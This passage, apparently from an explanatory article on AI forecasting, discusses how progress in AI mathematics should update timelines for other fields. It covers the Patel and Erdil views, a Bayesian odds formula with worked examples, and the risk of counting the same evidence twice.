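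The next few scores will be weak evidence of which pace is right. By mid-February 2027, the faster pace implies a best score of about 98% and the slower pace about 96%, a difference of under three families that could easily be luck. A new flagship model that still failed the same pictures as its predecessor would be better evidence of a stall. A large jump on the vision families without longer reasoning would suggest a change of method. If June passes without a score of 99% and nothing else has changed, the chance of reaching it by the end of the year should drop from 39% to 28%, because half the time has gone.

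### Should a crossing in one field change forecasts for another?

The results in mathematics led some people to change their forecasts for AI in other fields. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

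The researcher Ege Erdil saw the same results but kept to longer estimates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, Erdil gave roughly a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development so much that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work was 2040. The two positions are closer than the dates 2030 and 2040 make them look, because matching experts at their subjects is a lower threshold than automating all work. A forecaster can also give real weight to a very fast scenario while expecting a much slower one, as Erdil does.

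How far the news should move a forecast depends on how much more likely it was if the other crossing is near. In symbols,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the news if the crossing is near / chance of the news if it is not)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will match the best people in another field by 2030. If the breakthroughs in mathematics were three times as likely in a world where that happens as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 3 to 4 and the chance rises to 43%. If they were only one and a half times as likely, the chance rises to 27%.

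The ratio should be well above 1 when the same models and training methods drive both fields. General-purpose models did much of the mathematics, and forecasters underestimated progress in programming and revenue over the same period. The ratio should be close to 1 when the second field faces a gate that mathematics did not. Evidence from individual tasks suggests that fields differ greatly. On Humanity's First Exam, the kinds of question that were hardest for people tended to be easiest for models. The order in which researchers in the 2022 survey expected AI to reach the milestones had almost no correlation with the order in which AI later reached them.

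Even AI abilities in mathematics and programming do not improve exactly in step. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the index for software engineering.

The results for Cotra's January predictions were just as uneven. In August 2026, AI was already far ahead of her predictions in mathematics, but it was unclear whether an AI agent could organise even a child's birthday party from start to finish. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the milestones reached early were not a reason to mechanically raise the odds of more extreme ones.

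By that reasoning, Patel's conclusion is better supported for AI development than for all fields of expertise. Much of AI development is writing code and running experiments that produce a score, so a company can generate many attempts and keep the best, as it can with proofs. Choosing which experiments to run is harder to score. Many other experts work with patients, clients or physical equipment, where attempts are slow and mistakes can do serious harm, so the 2026 results in mathematics are weaker evidence about their fields.

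A forecaster should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone might have moved every forecast earlier when FrontierMath scores passed 40%, reasoning that AI in general was improving faster than expected. They would then have had less reason to move their forecasts again when AI solved the open problems than someone who had treated the scores as mere exam results.
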